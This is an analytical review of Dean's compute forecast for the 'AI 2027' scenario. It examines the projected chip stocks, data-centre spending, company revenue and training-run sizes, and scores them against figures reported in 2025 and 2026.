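"AI 2027" is a scenario published in April 2025 by a small group, the AI Futures Project. In it, the fictional company OpenBrain automates AI research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates the chips, training runs and money behind the story, measuring computing power in H100-equivalents.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
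|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI compute at year's end (H100-equivalents) | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |
| World spending on AI data centres | $270 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |
| Leading company's compute cost | $6 billion | $16 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |
| Leading company's revenue | $4 billion | $14 billion | $45 billion | $140 billion |

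World compute grows about 2.25 times a year in this forecast. The largest training run reaches 10²⁷ FLOP by May 2025, 4 × 10²⁷ by February 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ by March 2027. Dean builds each run from the supply of chips:

run = world compute × company's share × share used for training × speed × utilisation × time

The forecast for the run ending in February 2026 starts with 18 million H100-equivalents. It assumes that the leading company has 9 per cent of them and uses 40 per cent of its share for training, which comes to 648,000. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each and 30 per cent utilisation, these would perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in eight months.

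His sources include Epoch AI's trend in chip efficiency, the expansion plans of the chipmaker TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix, the research firm Omdia's estimates of server purchases, companies' announced budgets for 2025, and press reports about OpenAI's finances.

### The forecast against the list

World compute is the most clearly defined quantity. Dean counts only chips at least about a quarter as efficient as an H100. But he calls the total "available" and doesn't say whether a chip counts when a company buys it or when it starts running, and he names no source that would settle the forecast. Published growth rates also depend on what they measure. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total stock has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. The published rate for newly sold chips is 2.5 times a year.

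The forecast of the leading company's spending is harder to score because Dean gives two different sets of figures. One table has $16 billion, $40 billion and $100 billion for 2025 to 2027, and another has $12.5 billion, $30 billion and $120 billion. For the largest run, the operation count depends on the number format. Dean counts operations on 16-bit numbers and notes that his run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be 4 × 10²⁸ with 8-bit numbers. If the developer used 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI's database would record the higher figure.

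Dean links to an open spreadsheet of his data and explains most of his numbers, so readers can catch mistakes. For example, he writes that OpenAI's compute spending grew 11 to 22 times a year from 2022 to 2024. His inputs are $5.4 billion for 2024 and, for 2022, a $100 million training run that made up 20 to 40 per cent of spending. By those figures, spending grew 11 to 22 times over the whole two years, or 3.3 to 4.6 times a year. The mistake doesn't affect his projection, which he derived from chip supply and prices.

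Dean labels how certain each part of his forecast is instead of giving intervals. He calls four of the five parts "uncertain but informed" and the fifth, which divides a company's compute between uses, a best guess. The forecast of training runs is one of the four, even though it depends on that best guess. He does warn that it assumes the scenario's rapid AI progress. For the chips that each large company owned in early 2024, he started from Epoch AI ranges whose upper ends were about four times their lower ends, but he used values near the middle and did not carry the ranges into later calculations.

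Dean estimates Nvidia's output and scales it up to include other chipmakers in the total, assuming that Nvidia has about 60 per cent of the market. He makes no comparable adjustment for undisclosed training runs, and gives only a general warning that public information is scarce.

Dean also gives only one path for each quantity. To estimate purchases of AI servers in 2025, he assumed that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta would each spend a larger share of their budgets on them than in 2024. With the 2024 shares, his estimate of the four companies' combined spending would have been $141 billion instead of $183 billion.

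One reader objected more sharply to the revenue forecast, complaining that it extrapolated from two data points about a single company. Dean does write that he based the trend on OpenAI's revenue of $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024, and assumed that growth would gradually slow. A defender of the forecast conceded that the record covered only about two years, but said there was more than one figure per year and that company projections existed too. The defender also found the total plausible, given what AI can do in the scenario. Dean cites separate work by the forecasting company FutureSearch, which looked at how quickly the fastest-growing companies had gone from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue and at which AI products might sell.

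That makes the revenue path believable, but it doesn't show how wrong it could be. A line always fits two points exactly, which leaves no scatter from which to estimate an error. Revenue would reach $256 billion in 2027 if it kept quadrupling each year from $4 billion, and $108 billion if it tripled each year. Dean's $140 billion depends on how much slowing he chose to assume. The argument from the scenario's AI capabilities will persuade only people who already expect those capabilities.

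Dean reports no test on earlier data, though he could have used his own figures for 2024. He estimates that OpenAI used about 10²⁷ FLOP for training that year and that its largest pre-training run took 3 × 10²⁶, or 30 per cent. For later periods he assumes that one model uses the whole training budget. At 30 per cent, his estimate for the run ending in February 2026 would have been about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 4 × 10²⁷.

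Controlled studies are relevant to only a small part of a forecast about chips and money. To estimate the size of the model trained with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, Dean assumes that parameters grow with the square root of compute, in line with Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments. He starts from an estimated 200 billion active parameters for GPT-4o and multiplies compute by 1,000, which gives 6.3 trillion, though he puts the figure at roughly 10 trillion. The same calculation with Kaplan and colleagues' exponent would have given 31 trillion.

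The account of causes is the best part of the forecast. Dean splits growth in new computing power into better chips (1.35 times a year) and more chips (1.65 times). AI chips probably used at most 3 per cent of TSMC's capacity on two of its advanced processes in 2023, so he identifies the bottleneck as high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which connects memory to processors. Suppliers expected growth of about 1.5 to 1.6 times a year. Dean thought they would manage 2, then divided by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make. After 2027, he expects a shortage of silicon wafers to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25 times a year.

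The forecast is clearly dated, and Dean notes that he had not yet included Nvidia's latest announcements. The wider scenario shows why it matters to keep the original version. Its makers published a graph of the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, but the graph contained an error. When they later graded their prediction, progress was 1.04 times as fast as their model had predicted but only 0.66 times as fast as the graph had shown.

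### The outcome so far

| Prediction | Forecast | Later figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold, about 16 million running | Close |
| Leading company's compute cost, 2025 | $16 billion or $12.5 billion | $16 billion (OpenAI) | Close |
| Leading company's compute cost, 2026 | $40 billion or $30 billion | $50 billion planned (OpenAI) | Probably too low |
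| World spending on AI data centres, 2025 | $400 billion | $318 billion | Definitions differ |
| Largest training run by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP known (Grok 4) | Probably too high |
| Largest training run by March 2027 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | | Not yet due |

The chip and OpenAI spending figures come from Epoch AI, which took the $16 billion from press reports and the $50 billion from testimony by OpenAI's president. Dean's level for world compute was almost right, but only because two errors mostly cancelled out. His growth rate for 2025 was too low, at 2.1 times, when Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled, and his starting figure for the end of 2024 was about a quarter too high. His forecast would therefore score much worse on growth than on level.

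Dean's forecast for the leading company's chips was also close: 9 per cent of 18 million H100-equivalents, or 1.62 million, against Epoch AI's estimate of 1.74 million for OpenAI. Yet the largest known training run was an eighth of the size he predicted. The most likely explanation is his split of compute between uses, which he called a best guess. He expected the leading company to use 30 per cent of its compute to serve customers in 2025, but OpenAI used about half. He also assigned 40 per cent of all compute to training, and OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 took far less than that.

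Nobody outside the companies can be certain how large the largest training run was. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* called the scenario's model of 10²⁷ FLOP "increasingly plausible". A few months later, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) guessed, with extremely wide uncertainty, that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. The first model known to have used roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, GPT-6 Astra, came out 16 months after Dean expected such a run to finish.

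The revenue forecast was more accurate than the objection that it relied on only two data points might suggest. Lifland and Kokotajlo put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $20 billion, against the scenario's forecast of $18 billion for the end of 2025. Dean expected the leading company to reach an annual rate of $50 billion by the end of 2026, and Anthropic was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. One good result doesn't show that a trend through two points is reliable, especially when "the leading company" can mean OpenAI in one year and Anthropic in the next.

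Scoring Dean's forecast of world spending requires choosing a definition of spending. The $318 billion figure comes from the market research firm IDC, as quoted in the chip newsletter post *Weekly*. IDC also forecasts that the total will pass $1 trillion by 2029, which implies roughly $420 billion in 2026 if growth is steady. Epoch AI expects spending to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026. Dean's $600 billion for 2026 is too high by IDC's measure and too low by Epoch AI's.

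China's share is equally unclear. Dean puts it at about 12 per cent throughout. According to *Weekly*, Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which is 6 or 7 per cent of Epoch AI's world total, but Dean also counts chips that Chinese companies use abroad. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) still thought 12 per cent was reasonable, but they had too little data to grade the scenario's compute budget for the largest Chinese company.

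The scenario's writers graded themselves, which is a weakness, but they published each prediction and its resolution in a spreadsheet so that others could redo the work. In February 2026 they found compute growth mostly on pace, with the largest training run as a possible exception. Across all subjects, they judged that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's speed. That average weights each category equally, and weighting each prediction equally instead raises it to 75 per cent, largely because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute. Their August estimate of 70 to 90 per cent is not directly comparable, since by then they had dropped the compute predictions for late 2025.

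Later forecasts that agree with Dean's do not necessarily support it independently. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, for example, draws heavily on his projections to estimate world compute.

Dean's forecast is for 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The Metaculus estimate for the following day is 64.8 million, but only three people have contributed to it. Epoch AI's figures imply that buyers added about 13 million in 2025. If the computing power they buy each year keeps growing by a factor of 2.5, they will have bought about 137 million in total by the deadline. About 108 million would be running by then if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, and about 86 million if they take six. Dean's forecast could therefore turn out too low, nearly exact or too high, depending on which chips the grader counts.
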